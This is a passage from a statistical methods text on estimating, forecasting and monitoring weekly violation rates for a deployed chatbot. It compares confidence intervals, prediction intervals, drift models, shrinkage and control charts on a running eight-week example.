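In a logit-normal model, the log-odds of a violation instead follow a normal distribution across weeks. This makes it easy to add explanatory variables, such as the topic mix. But converting the average log-odds back into a rate gives the median week's rate, which is lower than the mean. For rare violations with a relative drift of 0.31, the gap is about 5%, so software that reports the converted value would give 0.57% for a long-run rate of 0.60%.

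A Bayesian analysis also needs prior distributions, and with only eight weeks of data the prior on τ affects the interval. In the beta-binomial model with a vague prior on μ, a uniform prior on the relative drift τ/μ gives a 95% interval for μ of 0.45% to 0.83%. A half-normal prior on τ/μ with a scale of 0.25, which puts 95% of its weight on relative drifts below 0.49, gives 0.47% to 0.78%.

Priors from benchmark research may be badly wrong for safety rates. Bowyer and colleagues simulate clustered test questions by drawing each cluster's accuracy from a beta distribution whose two parameters add up to d, where d is itself drawn from a distribution that averages 1. A small d means that accuracy differs greatly between clusters. For the running data, the best-fitting d is about 2,300 because the weekly violation rates are all low and close together. Under Bowyer and colleagues' distribution,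 the probability of a d that large is e⁻²³⁰⁰, so using it as a prior would give intervals that are far too wide. A prior on the relative drift is easier to judge, since a team can ask how often the weekly rate is likely to double or halve.

The table compares the intervals for the running data.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Binomial, Wilson | 0.53% to 0.68% |
| t-interval on weekly rates | 0.42% to 0.78% |
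| Effective sample size, Wilson | 0.47% to 0.77% |
| Effective sample size, Korn–Graubard | 0.43% to 0.81% |
| Random effects, normal quantile | 0.45% to 0.75% |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp | 0.42% to 0.78% |
| Beta-binomial, profile likelihood | 0.47% to 0.78% |
| Beta-binomial, all relative drifts equally likely | 0.45% to 0.83% |

Allowing for uncertainty in τ matters more than the choice of model. The Wilson interval with an effective sample size and the normal random-effects interval leave this uncertainty out and are 0.30 points wide, while the t-interval, Korn–Graubard, Hartung–Knapp and flat-prior Bayesian intervals include it and are 0.36 to 0.38 points wide. The profile-likelihood interval allows for it only approximately. It refits ρ for every candidate μ, but its cut-off of 1.92 assumes many weeks of data, and with eight weeks the interval is only 0.31 points wide.

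### Windows of different sizes

Multiplying the variance by φ gives the same result as adding τ² when all windows are the same size, but not otherwise. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, of one week's observed rate as an estimate of the long-run rate, using the values of φ and τ² from the running data.

| Labels in the week | Binomial | Multiplied by φ | With τ² added |
|---|---|---|---|
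| 500 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The multiplicative correction gives too small an error with 50,000 labels. It implies that a single week almost determines the long-run rate, which cannot be true if the rate itself moves by 0.19 points from week to week. With 500 labels it gives too large an error, because sampling error is already much larger than the drift.

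The two corrections also weight the weeks differently. In the earlier example, where the developer graded 20,000 conversations from week 5, the pooled estimate was 0.72%. The multiplicative method keeps that estimate and only widens the interval. The additive method gives week 5 about 1.24 times the weight of another week, so its estimate of the long-run rate is 0.61%.

The multiplicative form is correct when the excess variation comes from small clusters inside each window. Suppose a developer grades ten replies from every sampled conversation. Replies from the same conversation tend to be similar, which inflates the variance by the same factor whether the week contains 50 conversations or 5,000. If the underlying rate also varies between weeks, the developer can count conversations instead of replies, or use the clustered variance for vₜ and add τ² to it.

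Hospital regulators have faced the same choice. Most English hospitals had 30-day readmission rates outside limits that would have contained 99.8% of hospitals if the rates differed only by chance. The UK's Healthcare Commission adopted the additive form for its 2003–04 star ratings, reasoning that many small, unmeasured factors make hospitals' underlying rates differ.

*An over-dispersion model in meta-analysis* (Kulinskaya and Olkin, 2014) connects the multiplicative and additive forms through a general model in which the multiplicative factor contains a within-study correlation. The usual random-effects model is a special case. For weekly data, the factor is 1 + (nₜ − 1)ρ. It grows with the number of labels, nₜ, so multiplying the variance by it has almost the same effect as adding τ².

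### Weights that favour low-rate weeks

Random-effects software commonly calculates each week's sampling variance from that week's own rate. A week that happens to have few violations then appears to have a small variance, so it gets more weight and pulls the average down.

In the running example, weights of 1/vₜ calculated in this way give an average of 0.54% instead of 0.60%. Adding τ² makes the weights more equal, but the estimate is still only 0.58%. Even when the rate is constant, the average over many weeks is roughly one violation per week too low, a bias of about 3% when there are 30 violations a week and about 20% when there are five. A week with no violations has an estimated variance of zero and would get infinite weight, so programs add an arbitrary small number to the count.

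Using the pooled rate to calculate every week's sampling variance removes the problem, because the weights then depend only on the sample sizes. The beta-binomial model also avoids it.

### Estimates of zero and too few weeks

By chance, the observed variation between weeks can be smaller than binomial sampling alone would produce. The moment estimate of τ² is then zero, and the normal random-effects interval shrinks to the binomial one. With eight weeks of data, this happens 57% of the time when the true rate is constant. With a relative drift of 0.31, as in the running data, it happens about 3% of the time at 30 expected violations a week, 17% at ten, 30% at five and 47% at 1.5. For a rare harm, an estimate of zero is therefore almost no evidence that the rate is constant.

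The t-interval can be narrower than the binomial interval, which happens in roughly a third of eight-week samples if the rate is constant. Since τ² cannot be negative, the binomial variance is a sensible minimum for random samples of independent conversations. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) apply the same rule to surveys in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, using the actual sample size whenever the effective sample size is larger. A Hartung–Knapp interval needs a similar safeguard, with q set to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

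The number of weeks limits every method that estimates τ from the data alone. If weeks varied as much as they do in the running data, a t-interval would extend 0.54 points either side of the estimate after three weeks, 0.34 after four, 0.18 after eight and 0.12 after sixteen. Parker and colleagues send an otherwise acceptable estimate to a statistician for review if it has fewer than eight degrees of freedom. The running data cover eight weeks and so give seven, one too few to avoid review.

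With very few weeks, it is better to estimate τ from separate data. Qiu tested this approach on benchmarks whose problems came from a few shared sources. Qiu multiplied the ordinary error bar by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of problems per source and ρ comes from separate pilot data. This brought coverage for single-attempt scores to between 93% and 98%. For a safety rate, the pilot data could be weekly counts from an earlier model. The developer then has to argue that the new model drifts about as much as the old one.

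A developer can also pool data across categories. If twenty rare categories each produce 1.5 violations a week, no single category has enough data to estimate τ usefully, but a hierarchical model can estimate one typical relative drift for all of them. This assumes that the categories drift by similar proportions. An attack that affects only one category, or an update that moves them all at once, would violate the model's assumptions.

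### Rare violations

The t-interval is a poor fit for counts such as the 0, 1, 2, 0, 5, 1, 1 and 2 violations in the earlier rare-category example. The estimated rate is 30 per 100,000, with a t-interval of 3 to 57 and a Korn–Graubard interval of 9 to 71. The t-interval is symmetric around the estimate, but the distribution of such counts is skewed to the right, so the upper limit is likely to be too low.

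The t-interval clearly fails in the more extreme case where all the violations in eight weeks fall in one week. The standard error then equals the average rate, however many violations there were, so the interval's lower limit is negative.

When no week contains a violation, neither φ nor τ² can be estimated. Parker and colleagues use the actual sample size in this case and flag the result for review. For safety data, the ordinary upper bound is nearly right unless the relative drift is very large. Suppose none of the 40,000 conversations contained a violation. The exact version of the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 7.5 per 100,000. If the weekly rates follow a beta distribution, the bound rises only to 7.6 with a relative drift of 0.31 and to 9.1 with a relative drift of 1.

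When a category produces less than one violation a week, drift matters less because sampling error is the larger source of uncertainty. This reasoning does not apply to a harm that is absent in most weeks and then common for one week. Eight weeks without a violation provide little evidence about such a harm, and no formula for the long-run rate can make up for the missing evidence.

### Correlation between neighbouring weeks

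Changes to a deployed system often last more than a week. Anthropic's lower default for reasoning, for example, lasted about five weeks. If such changes affect a safety rate, a week with a high rate will tend to follow another, so eight weeks of data will contain less information than eight independent draws.

Let λ be the correlation between the underlying rates of neighbouring weeks, and suppose that it fades geometrically, so that rates two weeks apart have a correlation of λ². In a long series, the between-week part of the variance is larger than for independent weeks by a factor of

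(1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5, the factor is 3, so eight weeks count as 2.7 independent weeks. The formula gives a slightly larger factor than it should for short series. The exact factor for eight weeks is 2.5, which makes them equivalent to 3.2 independent weeks. The factor applies only to τ², because sampling errors in different weeks are independent.

Correlation also makes the estimate of τ² too low. Neighbouring weeks have similar rates, so eight consecutive weeks cover less of the range that the system would show over a year. With λ = 0.5, the estimate from eight weeks is on average about a fifth too low. Correcting for both effects raises the standard error in the running data from 0.077 to about 0.124 percentage points. Even if the t percentile stayed at 2.36, the interval would run from 0.31% to 0.89%.

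Eight weeks is too short a period to estimate λ precisely. In the running data, the observed correlation between one week's rate and the next is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.35, so the true correlation could be zero or well above 0.5.

The simplest remedy is to use longer windows, since averages over longer periods are less correlated. If λ is 0.5 for weeks, it is about 0.38 for fortnights and 0.21 for four-week periods. But the t percentile rises quickly as the number of windows falls. In the running data, four fortnights give 0.60% ± 0.26 points, while two four-week periods give ± 1.33 points, which is too wide to be useful.

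Autocorrelation-consistent standard errors keep the weekly windows and add the estimated covariances between nearby weeks to the variance. A common version gives less weight to weeks that are further apart:

variance of p̂ = [g₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(L + 1)) gⱼ]/T

Here g₀ is the average squared deviation of the weekly rates from their mean, and gⱼ is the sum of the products of deviations j weeks apart, divided by T. The sum in the formula runs from j = 1 to a chosen maximum L. For the data in the running example, the standard error is 0.077 points with L = 1, no larger than before, and 0.071 points with L = 2.

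Low estimated covariances are not good evidence that the weeks are independent, because the deviations from the sample mean always add up to zero, which pushes the estimates down. Including all the covariances at full weight would make the estimated variance exactly zero. For eight weeks with λ = 0.5 and negligible sampling error, the estimate with L = 1 averages only a third of the true variance.

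A block bootstrap resamples runs of consecutive weeks, which preserves the correlation within each run. With four-week blocks, the running example has five overlapping blocks, with 99, 131, 136, 142 and 141 violations. Each bootstrap sample joins two of them, giving only 25 equally likely results. The middle 95% of these results runs from 0.50% to 0.71%. This is narrower than the t-interval, even though the bootstrap is supposed to account for correlation between weeks as well.

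Qiu found a similar failure when resampling whole sources of benchmark problems. Coverage of a nominal 95% interval was 85% with ten templates, 53% with two software repositories and zero with one, because a single source contains no information about how sources differ.

These methods become useful with dozens of windows. For a short series, the developer can compute the interval for several assumed values of λ and report how it changes. Stored conversations or weekly counts from an earlier model may show which values are plausible.

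### Choosing a method

For windows of similar size with at least ten or so violations in each, the t-interval is hard to improve on. It is easy to explain, and it remains valid when graders or users make labels within a week dependent on one another. With fewer violations, the Korn–Graubard interval is better because it accounts for the skew in the counts. Either way, the developer should also calculate the binomial interval and report whichever interval is wider.

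When windows differ greatly in size, a random-effects model with pooled sampling variances and the Hartung–Knapp correction is appropriate. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when the counts are very small and past models or related categories provide other evidence about drift. It is also the natural choice when the same analysis has to adjust for changes in traffic.

With fewer than about five windows, an interval for the long-run rate depends mostly on borrowed values of τ, so the average for the measured period may be the only rate worth reporting. That may also be the case when the rate shows a clear trend.

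The developer should choose a method before seeing the counts. In the running data, the lower limit ranges from 0.42% to 0.47% across methods, and the upper limit from 0.75% to 0.83%. A developer that had promised to keep its long-run rate below 0.80% could pass or fail depending on which method it chose.

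## Estimating the current rate and the range for the next window

An interval for the long-run rate describes an average over good and bad weeks, so the current rate and next week's rate can both lie well outside it.

### How many weeks to average

The simplest estimate of the current rate uses only the latest week. For week 8 of the running data, this estimate is 0.68%, with a Wilson interval of 0.49% to 0.95%. The interval is wide because the sample contained only 34 violations.

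Averaging several recent weeks reduces sampling error but adds error from drift, since the earlier weeks may have had different rates. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, derive an error bound with these two parts for a service that sends each request to one of several language models. The sampling part shrinks with the square root of the window's length, and the drift part adds up all the changes within the window.

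The best length depends on the kind of drift. Let σ² be the sampling variance of one week's rate, and suppose that the weekly rates are independent draws with variance τ². As an estimate of the latest week's rate, an average over the last k weeks then has an expected squared error of

τ²(1 − 1/k) + σ²/k

The error is smallest at k = 1 if τ² is larger than σ². If τ² is smaller, the error keeps falling as k grows. In the running data, τ² is about three times σ², so the latest week alone gives a smaller error than any longer average.

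A random walk behaves differently. Each week's rate equals the previous week's plus an independent step with variance ω², so recent weeks are more informative than distant ones. The expected squared error is then

ω²(k − 1)(2k − 1)/(6k) + σ²/k

The table shows the square roots of these errors, in percentage points, for weekly samples like those in the running data.

| Weeks averaged | Constant rate | Independent weekly rates, τ = 0.19 | Random walk, steps of 0.05 | Random walk, steps of 0.10 |
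|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.153 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.171 | 0.072 | 0.108 |
| 8 | 0.039 | 0.179 | 0.083 | 0.153 |

The estimated rate depends on how many weeks of data are included. In the running data, it is 0.68% from the last week, 0.58% from the last two, about 0.70% from the last four and 0.60% from all eight.

### Shrinking the latest week towards the average

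A developer can also combine the latest week with the average over all weeks:

estimate = w · (latest week's rate) + (1 − w) · (average rate), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) gives this weight for estimating the effect in a single medical study when other studies are available. If τ² is known and the sampling errors are equal, it gives the lowest expected squared error of any weighted average of this kind. Statisticians call the method shrinkage, because it pulls every week's rate towards the average. For windows of equal size, w is 1 − 1/φ.

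In the running data, the weight w on week 8's rate is 0.75, so the estimate for week 8 is 0.75 × 0.68% + 0.25 × 0.60%, or 0.66%. Its standard error is 0.096 percentage points, compared with 0.109 for the latest week alone, and the 95% interval is 0.47% to 0.85%. That interval treats τ as known. Over the range of τ compatible with the eight weeks of data, w runs from 0.40 to 0.94, but the estimate moves only from 0.63% to 0.68% because week 8's rate was close to the average.

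Shrinkage changes the estimates for extreme weeks more. It lowers the estimate for week 5 from 1.04% to 0.93%, which is reasonable because the highest of eight weekly rates is probably high partly by chance. Shrinkage is also stronger for rare harms. With 1.5 expected violations a week and the same relative drift of 0.31, w is only 0.13, so a week with five violations has an estimated rate of 39 per 100,000 instead of the observed 100.

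After a real change, shrinkage biases the estimate towards the old rate. If a new system prompt doubled the rate from 0.60% to 1.2%, the shrunken estimate would average about 1.05%. A team judging a specific change should therefore use the raw rate.

### Letting the data choose the window

Since nobody knows the pattern of drift in advance, some methods choose the window from the data. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, calculate the average over the last k periods for every possible k. For labels that are 0 or 1, each average gets an allowance for sampling error,

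ψₖ = vₖ √(2 ln(2/δ)/Nₖ) + 8 ln(2/δ)/[3(Nₖ − 1)]

where Nₖ is the number of labels in the window, vₖ is their standard deviation and δ is a small probability of error. The method then compares each window with all the shorter ones. If two averages differ by more than the sum of their allowances, the excess counts as evidence that the longer window contains outdated data. The chosen window has the smallest sum of its allowance and its largest excess.

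Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method's error is at most three times the smallest achievable sum of drift and sampling allowance. If the rate changed abruptly K weeks ago and has been constant since, the method is about as accurate as an analyst who knew K, apart from a logarithmic factor.

Their experiments tested a related task, using recent data to choose among several candidate models. On the weekly share of machine-learning preprints that were about deep learning, which drifted slowly, the adaptive method had a mean squared error of 0.0024. Using only the latest week gave 0.0067, and a fixed window of 64 weeks gave 0.0017. On Dubai apartment prices, which moved more abruptly, the adaptive method's error was 0.071, while fixed windows ranged from 0.069 to 0.095. Some fixed window did slightly better on both data sets, but the adaptive method avoided the worst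 choices without requiring the pattern of drift to be known in advance. In a simulation with large shifts and little noise, it beat every fixed window.

The method is less helpful on the running data. Han and colleagues set δ to 0.1 in their experiments and dropped the second term of the allowance. With those settings, the allowance is 0.28 percentage points for one week and 0.09 for eight. No two windows disagree by more than 0.13 points, so there is no excess and the method picks all eight weeks. If the weekly rates scatter independently, the eight-week window is the worst row of the table above.

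Every window ends in the present, so one bad week followed by a return to normal hardly affects the comparison. The method is also slow to react to new changes. If the first seven weeks had all been at 0.60%, the eighth would have needed a rate of about 1.14% before the method dropped even the oldest week. It works better for lasting shifts and large samples than for week-to-week variation in a rare harm.

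ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a growing window of recent observations, tests every way of splitting it in two, and drops the older part when the two averages differ by too much. A temporary spike can distort its estimate. If the test had fired in week 5 and dropped weeks 1 to 4, the remaining window would average about 0.70% by week 8, because it would still contain the spike.

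### The range for next week's rate

A forecast for next week has two sources of error even if sampling error in the coming week is ignored. Next week's underlying rate will differ from the long-run rate by an amount with variance τ², and the estimate of the long-run rate has its own variance, SE². If the process is stable and next week is independent of the past, the two errors are independent, so their variances add up. The prediction interval is

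p̂ ± t · √(τ̂² + SE²)

In the running data, τ̂² is 3.50 × 10⁻⁶ and SE² is 0.59 × 10⁻⁶, so the combined standard deviation is 0.202 percentage points. With t = 2.36 for seven degrees of freedom, next week's underlying rate should fall between 0.12% and 1.08%. Higgins and colleagues, who proposed this interval for medical studies, used one fewer degree of freedom, which widens it slightly to 0.11% to 1.09%. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes their use of the t distribution as an ad hoc adjustment for the uncertainty in τ.

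The rate observed in next week's sample also includes sampling error, so its variance is τ̂² + SE² + σ². For a sample of 5,000 conversations, the range is 0.06% to 1.14%. When all windows have the same size, the formula reduces to

p̂ ± t · s √(1 + 1/T)

where s is the standard deviation of the observed weekly rates, so there is no need to estimate τ at all. A manager planning staff needs the range for the underlying rate, while an analyst comparing next week's sample with the forecast needs the range for the observed rate.

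A binomial forecast would put next week's observed rate between 0.37% and 0.83%. If weeks vary as much as the running data suggest, that range would contain the rate only about two-thirds of the time.

More labels from the same eight weeks would hardly narrow the forecast. Even with unlimited labels, the range for the underlying rate would extend 0.47 points either side of the estimate, compared with 0.48 now. Many more weeks of data would reduce this to 0.37 points, which is 1.96 times τ. Narrowing it further would require a steadier system or a better explanation of why the rate varies from week to week.

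Higgins and colleagues illustrate how an average differs from a forecast with 14 studies of people with eating disorders, who did worse than healthy people at switching between tasks. The interval for the average difference ran from 0.19 to 0.53 standard deviations, entirely above zero. The range for a new study ran from −0.01 to 0.74, so a similar study might find no difference.

### Working on the logit scale

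The forecast range of 0.12% to 1.08% is symmetric around 0.60%, but violation rates are unlikely to vary symmetrically because a rate can easily double but cannot fall below zero. With slightly more drift, the lower limit would be negative.

An interval for the long-run rate can still be reliable when weekly values are skewed, because their average tends towards a normal distribution. A forecast covers a single week, so averaging doesn't help, and the shape of the weekly distribution directly affects the forecast's limits.

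The usual remedy is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and convert the limits back into rates. When rates are low, equal distances on this scale correspond roughly to equal ratios between rates. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of research on breathlessness, used this method because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Its interval extended 2τ on either side of the estimated average, which is somewhat too narrow because it leaves out the error in that average.

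The log-odds for the eight weeks in the running data have a mean of −5.163 and a variance of 0.118. The sampling variance of one week's log-odds is about 1/[np(1 − p)], or 0.034, so τ² is 0.085 on this scale. The variance for next week's underlying log-odds is 0.085 + 0.118/8 = 0.099, and multiplying its square root by 2.36 gives ±0.745. Converted back to rates, the limits are 0.27% and 1.19%. The same calculation for the observed rate gives 0.24% to 1.34%, or about 12 to 67 violations in a sample of 5,000.

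Both limits are higher than on the original scale and more believable. The original range for the observed rate included weeks with only four violations, although no week had fewer than 18. For a system that handles a million conversations a week, the logit range corresponds to 2,700 to 11,900 violating conversations. Log-odds are undefined for a week without violations, so rare categories need a model of the counts.

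### How often prediction intervals are right

The best evidence for data of this kind comes from toxicology, where laboratories check whether the untreated animals or cells in a new experiment resemble those in earlier ones. Menssen and Rathjens (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, build on an interval that Menssen and Schaarschmidt proposed in 2019. For a new sample of n* items and N past items, the predicted number of events is

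n*p̂ ± 1.96 √[φ · n*p̂(1 − p̂) · (1 + n*/N)]

In the running data, this gives 30 ± 22.5, or 8 to 52 violations. This range comes from the quasi-binomial version, which multiplies the binomial variance by a constant φ. In a beta-binomial version, the inflation depends on the size of each sample.

Both formulas are symmetric and use 1.96, so they tend to be too narrow when there are few past groups. Menssen and Rathjens correct this by simulating thousands of histories from the fitted model, each with one new sample. They adjust the lower and upper multipliers separately until the new sample falls outside each limit 2.5% of the time.

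Their simulations include settings close to the running data, with 10 past groups of 18,000 cells, event rates of 0.1% and 1%, and φ of 3 or 5. Both calibrated intervals and a Bayesian logit-normal model covered close to 95% of new samples in most settings with low to moderate excess variation. A Bayesian beta-binomial model often covered too few new samples and sometimes failed to produce a usable answer. Limits based on binomial variance alone did well when φ was about 1, but their coverage fell below 20% in the most variable settings.

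The beta-binomial version needs the calibration for another reason. Its published formula, which also appears in the software manual *Package {predint}*, calculates the error in the average as if all past items belonged to one correlated group. In the running data, that would widen the range of 8 to 52 violations to about 2 to 58. The calibration largely compensates for this because it applies the same formula to the simulated histories.

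Two popular shortcuts did poorly. The mean plus or minus two standard deviations puts the upper limit too low when the counts are skewed, which causes too many false alarms in safety data. The coverage of the range from the lowest to the highest past value depends on the number of past weeks. If nine weeks are interchangeable, the chance that the ninth falls between the extremes of the first eight is 7/9, or 78%, and it takes 39 past weeks to reach 95%. In *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data*, Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods for counts without a fixed sample size and again found that calibrated intervals controlled the error rate best.

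Even a well-behaved method achieves its intended coverage only on average. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated 3,024 scenarios and recorded how much of the true distribution each interval covered. In one scenario with seven studies, true differences accounted for 71% of the variance in the observed results, compared with 75% in the running data. In that scenario, a bootstrap method covered about 94% of the true distribution on average, and the other methods, including the Higgins interval, covered about 80% to 90%.

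The median coverage of the bootstrap and t-based intervals in that scenario was 98% to 99%. Most intervals were therefore wider than necessary, but a minority, computed from data that happened to vary little, were much too narrow. An analyst with one data set cannot tell whether their interval is too wide or too narrow.

For windows of equal size, the interval for the observed rate avoids part of this problem. It does not subtract an estimated sampling variance, so its coverage is exactly 95% on average if the observed weekly rates are normally distributed. A cautious developer can also use it for the underlying rate, though it will be somewhat wider than an interval built for that rate.

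### When earlier weeks are a poor guide

All these forecasts assume that the weeks are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another. Higgins and colleagues point out that this assumption is inappropriate when a known factor matters. In weekly safety data, the order of the weeks and the release dates are both such factors.

If the rate follows a random walk, it has no long-run mean to return to, and each week ahead adds another step to the forecast error. The forecast variance h weeks ahead is the variance of the current estimate plus hω². One can estimate ω² by subtracting 2σ² from the average squared change between successive weeks. In the running data, this gives steps of about 0.22 percentage points. The table compares the resulting forecasts with those from a stable process.

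| Weeks ahead | Stable process | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.48 | ±0.47 |
| 4 | ±0.48 | ±0.89 |
| 12 | ±0.48 | ±1.51 |

The intervals in the random-walk column treat ω as known, so they are, if anything, too narrow. The two models' forecasts are nearly the same for next week but differ by a factor of three for the next quarter. Eight weeks of data are not enough to show which model is right, though the successive changes look slightly more like independent scatter than a random walk. A forecast for next week is therefore much more reliable than one for a year of service.

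Fitting a trend makes distant forecasts even less certain. A straight line fitted to the running data rises by 0.034 percentage points a week, with a standard error of 0.033. It predicts an observed rate of 0.75% in week 9, with a 95% range of 0.08% to 1.42%. By week 20 the prediction is 1.13% and the upper limit is 2.5%. The slope is about one standard error from zero, so there is little reason to extrapolate it.

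A release breaks the series at a known date. The earlier weeks still help estimate how much the rate ordinarily varies, but not its new level. Suppose a new version has 50 violations in 5,000 conversations in its first week, or 1.00%. The Wilson interval for that week is 0.76% to 1.32%. For the new version's long-run rate, the developer can reuse the old τ on the logit scale, which gives 0.53% to 1.87%. This assumes that the new version drifts by similar proportions and that τ is known exactly.

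Before the release, no such sample exists, so the range must be wider still. In the figures from Williams and colleagues, rates in the content categories changed by a median factor of 1.5 from one model to the next. If the logarithms of such changes are normally distributed around zero, adding them to the ordinary variation gives a forecast of roughly 0.15% to 2.1% for the first week. Part of the 1.5 factor is sampling error, so this range may be too wide. Lee and Wong similarly recommend larger error margins for newly deployed models until enough audited data arrive.

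### Models that update every week

State-space models treat the underlying rate as a hidden quantity that moves between windows and estimate it afresh whenever a new sample arrives. The simplest is the local-level model:

observed rate = level + sampling error (variance σ²)

next week's level = this week's level + step (variance ω²)

Let P be the variance of the current estimate. Before the next sample arrives, the estimated level stays the same and its variance grows to P + ω². The new observation then moves the estimate by a fraction K of the gap between the observed and predicted rates, where

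K = (P + ω²)/(P + ω² + σ²)

and the variance falls to Kσ². With steps of 0.22 percentage points, K settles at 0.83 in the running data. The estimate before week 8 is 0.51%, the observed rate is 0.68%, and the updated estimate is 0.65%. With steps of 0.10 points, K would be 0.59 and the estimate 0.64%. Shrinkage pulls the latest week towards the average of the whole period, while this model pulls it towards the recent past.

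For rare violations, a dynamic binomial model uses the binomial distribution of the counts instead of the normal approximation. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) uses such a model to track the accuracy of text classifiers at each level of confidence, and the same steps work for a violation rate.

The model starts from the log-odds of the rate, which it writes as a sum:

ln[pₜ/(1 − pₜ)] = level + seasonal term + effects of known inputs

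The seasonal term is a wave with a known period, such as seven days. The inputs are features the developer can measure before any grading, for example the share of role-play conversations. All the components may change a little between windows. A discount factor λ controls the evolution variance, which is the uncertainty these changes add. Setting λ = 0.8 divides the variance from the last window by 0.8, which increases it by a quarter.

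The model then predicts the mean and variance of the log-odds for the coming window and finds the beta distribution that matches them. If the beta distribution has parameters r and s, and the window has x violations in n conversations, the updated parameters are r + x and s + n − x. Finally, the model converts the updated distribution back into a mean and variance for the log-odds and uses them to revise the level and the other components. Brom found that a common shortcut for the matching step fails when each window has only a few labels, and solved the matching equations numerically instead.

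When the model has only a level, the procedure is approximately a running count in which older weeks count for less. Each week it multiplies the old totals of violations and conversations by λ and adds that week's counts. For the running example with λ = 0.8, the totals are equivalent to 131 violations in 20,800 conversations, or 0.63%.

With λ = 0.8, the forecast for next week's underlying rate would be 0.51% to 0.76%, about a quarter as wide as the range from the stable-process formula. It is this narrow because λ = 0.8 gives the newest week only a fifth of the weight and implies weekly steps of about 0.03 percentage points, far smaller than those estimated from the data. A developer can choose λ by forecasting each past week from the weeks before it and keeping the value that makes the observed counts most probable, though eight weeks of data allow only seven such tests.

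Brom's results support simple models. After two kinds of simulated change that made decisions worse, a standard forgetting rule let accuracy fall below the promised 95% in 57% and 38% of windows. The dynamic model with only a level reduced this to 28% and 23%. But the standard rule did just as well, at 26% and 22%, once Brom lowered its λ to match the dynamic model's 0.80, so the improvement came from forgetting faster.

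Seasonal terms helped when the disturbance followed a cycle and the model was given the cycle's period. They cut the share of windows below the promised level from 51% to 32%, but required 267 more human labels per 1,000 decisions. Recalculating the acceptance threshold in every window left under 1% of windows below that level. The additional inputs made no measurable difference.

The model also has a formal guarantee that, when the acceptance rule is strict enough, accuracy stays above the promised level with a stated probability. The proof assumes that the rate evolves as the model describes, and Brom notes that the guarantee no longer holds if it doesn't. Brom also notes that no component can anticipate a change if past labels and current inputs carry no information about it. An example would be a change in a chatbot's violation rate caused by an unannounced fault in the serving system.

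## Checking the rate every week without false alarms

Each weekly 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate. Even if that rate never changes, the chance that at least one of 52 independent weekly intervals misses it is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the average number of misses is 2.6 a year. A team that tracks twenty categories would average 52 misses a year.

Updating one pooled interval every week reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Successive pooled intervals share most of their data, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Over 52 equally spaced updates, there is still about a 32% chance that at least one interval excludes the true rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with yes-or-no outcomes that had a constant 60% probability. They repeatedly recalculated an ordinary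 90% lower bound as each sequence grew to 1,000 outcomes. The bound had the intended error rate at a single sample size chosen in advance, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

If the team knows how many times it will check the rate, it can divide the 5% risk of a false alarm among the checks. For 52 weekly intervals, that means replacing 1.96 standard errors with 3.30. The Wilson interval for week 5 of the running data is then 0.66% to 1.63%, which still excludes the pooled rate of 0.60%. When each interval uses a separate week's data, this correction makes the intervals only slightly wider than necessary. For pooled intervals, it ignores the overlap in the data, and Podkopaev and Ramdas show that it makes the bounds looser than necessary.

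### Control charts

A control chart plots each week's rate between two limits and raises an alarm when a point falls outside them. The version for proportions, the p-chart, uses binomial limits:

p̄ ± 3 √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nₜ)

In the running data, the limits are 0.27% and 0.93%, so a week triggers an alarm if it has 13 or fewer violations in 5,000, or 47 or more. If the rate were constant, a false alarm would occur in about one year in seven. Week 5, with 52 violations, triggers an alarm.

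The p-chart gives far too many false alarms when the true rate ordinarily varies from week to week. If weeks differ as much as they do in the running data, about 13% of ordinary weeks will fall outside the limits, or nearly seven a year. Larger samples make this worse because they narrow the limits without reducing the drift. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives 20 weeks of figures on how many patients in English emergency departments were seen within four hours. The weekly share varied only between 94.6% and 96.2%, but with about 280,000 patients a week, at least 15 of the 20 weeks fall outside the p-chart's limits.

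David Laney, a quality engineer, published a remedy in 2002 called the p′-chart (pronounced "p prime"). Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, measures the variation between weeks instead of assuming that it is binomial. The first step is to express each week's rate as a number of binomial standard errors from the average:

zₜ = (pₜ − p̄)/√(p̄(1 − p̄)/nₜ)

The next step is to average the absolute differences between successive values of z, known as moving ranges, and divide by 1.128. That constant converts the average difference between two normal values into a standard deviation. The result, σ_z, is the factor by which to multiply the width of the p-chart's limits.

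The weekly counts in the running data change by 6, 8, 17, 17, 21, 7 and 10, an average of 12.3. Dividing this average by the binomial standard error of 5.46 violations and then by 1.128 gives σ_z = 2.0. The upper limit rises to 1.25%, or about 63 violations, and the lower limit falls below zero, so week 5 no longer triggers an alarm.

The factor of 2.0 is close to √φ because both measure excess variation. If the rate jumps and stays at its new level, however, φ rises a lot, while only one moving range is large, so the p′-chart's limits stay fairly narrow and later weeks can still fall outside them. If the rate in the running data doubled to 1.2% and otherwise varied as before, each new week would have about a 40% chance of exceeding the p′-chart's limit and nearly a 90% chance of exceeding the p-chart's.

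### Whether week 5 should have raised an alarm

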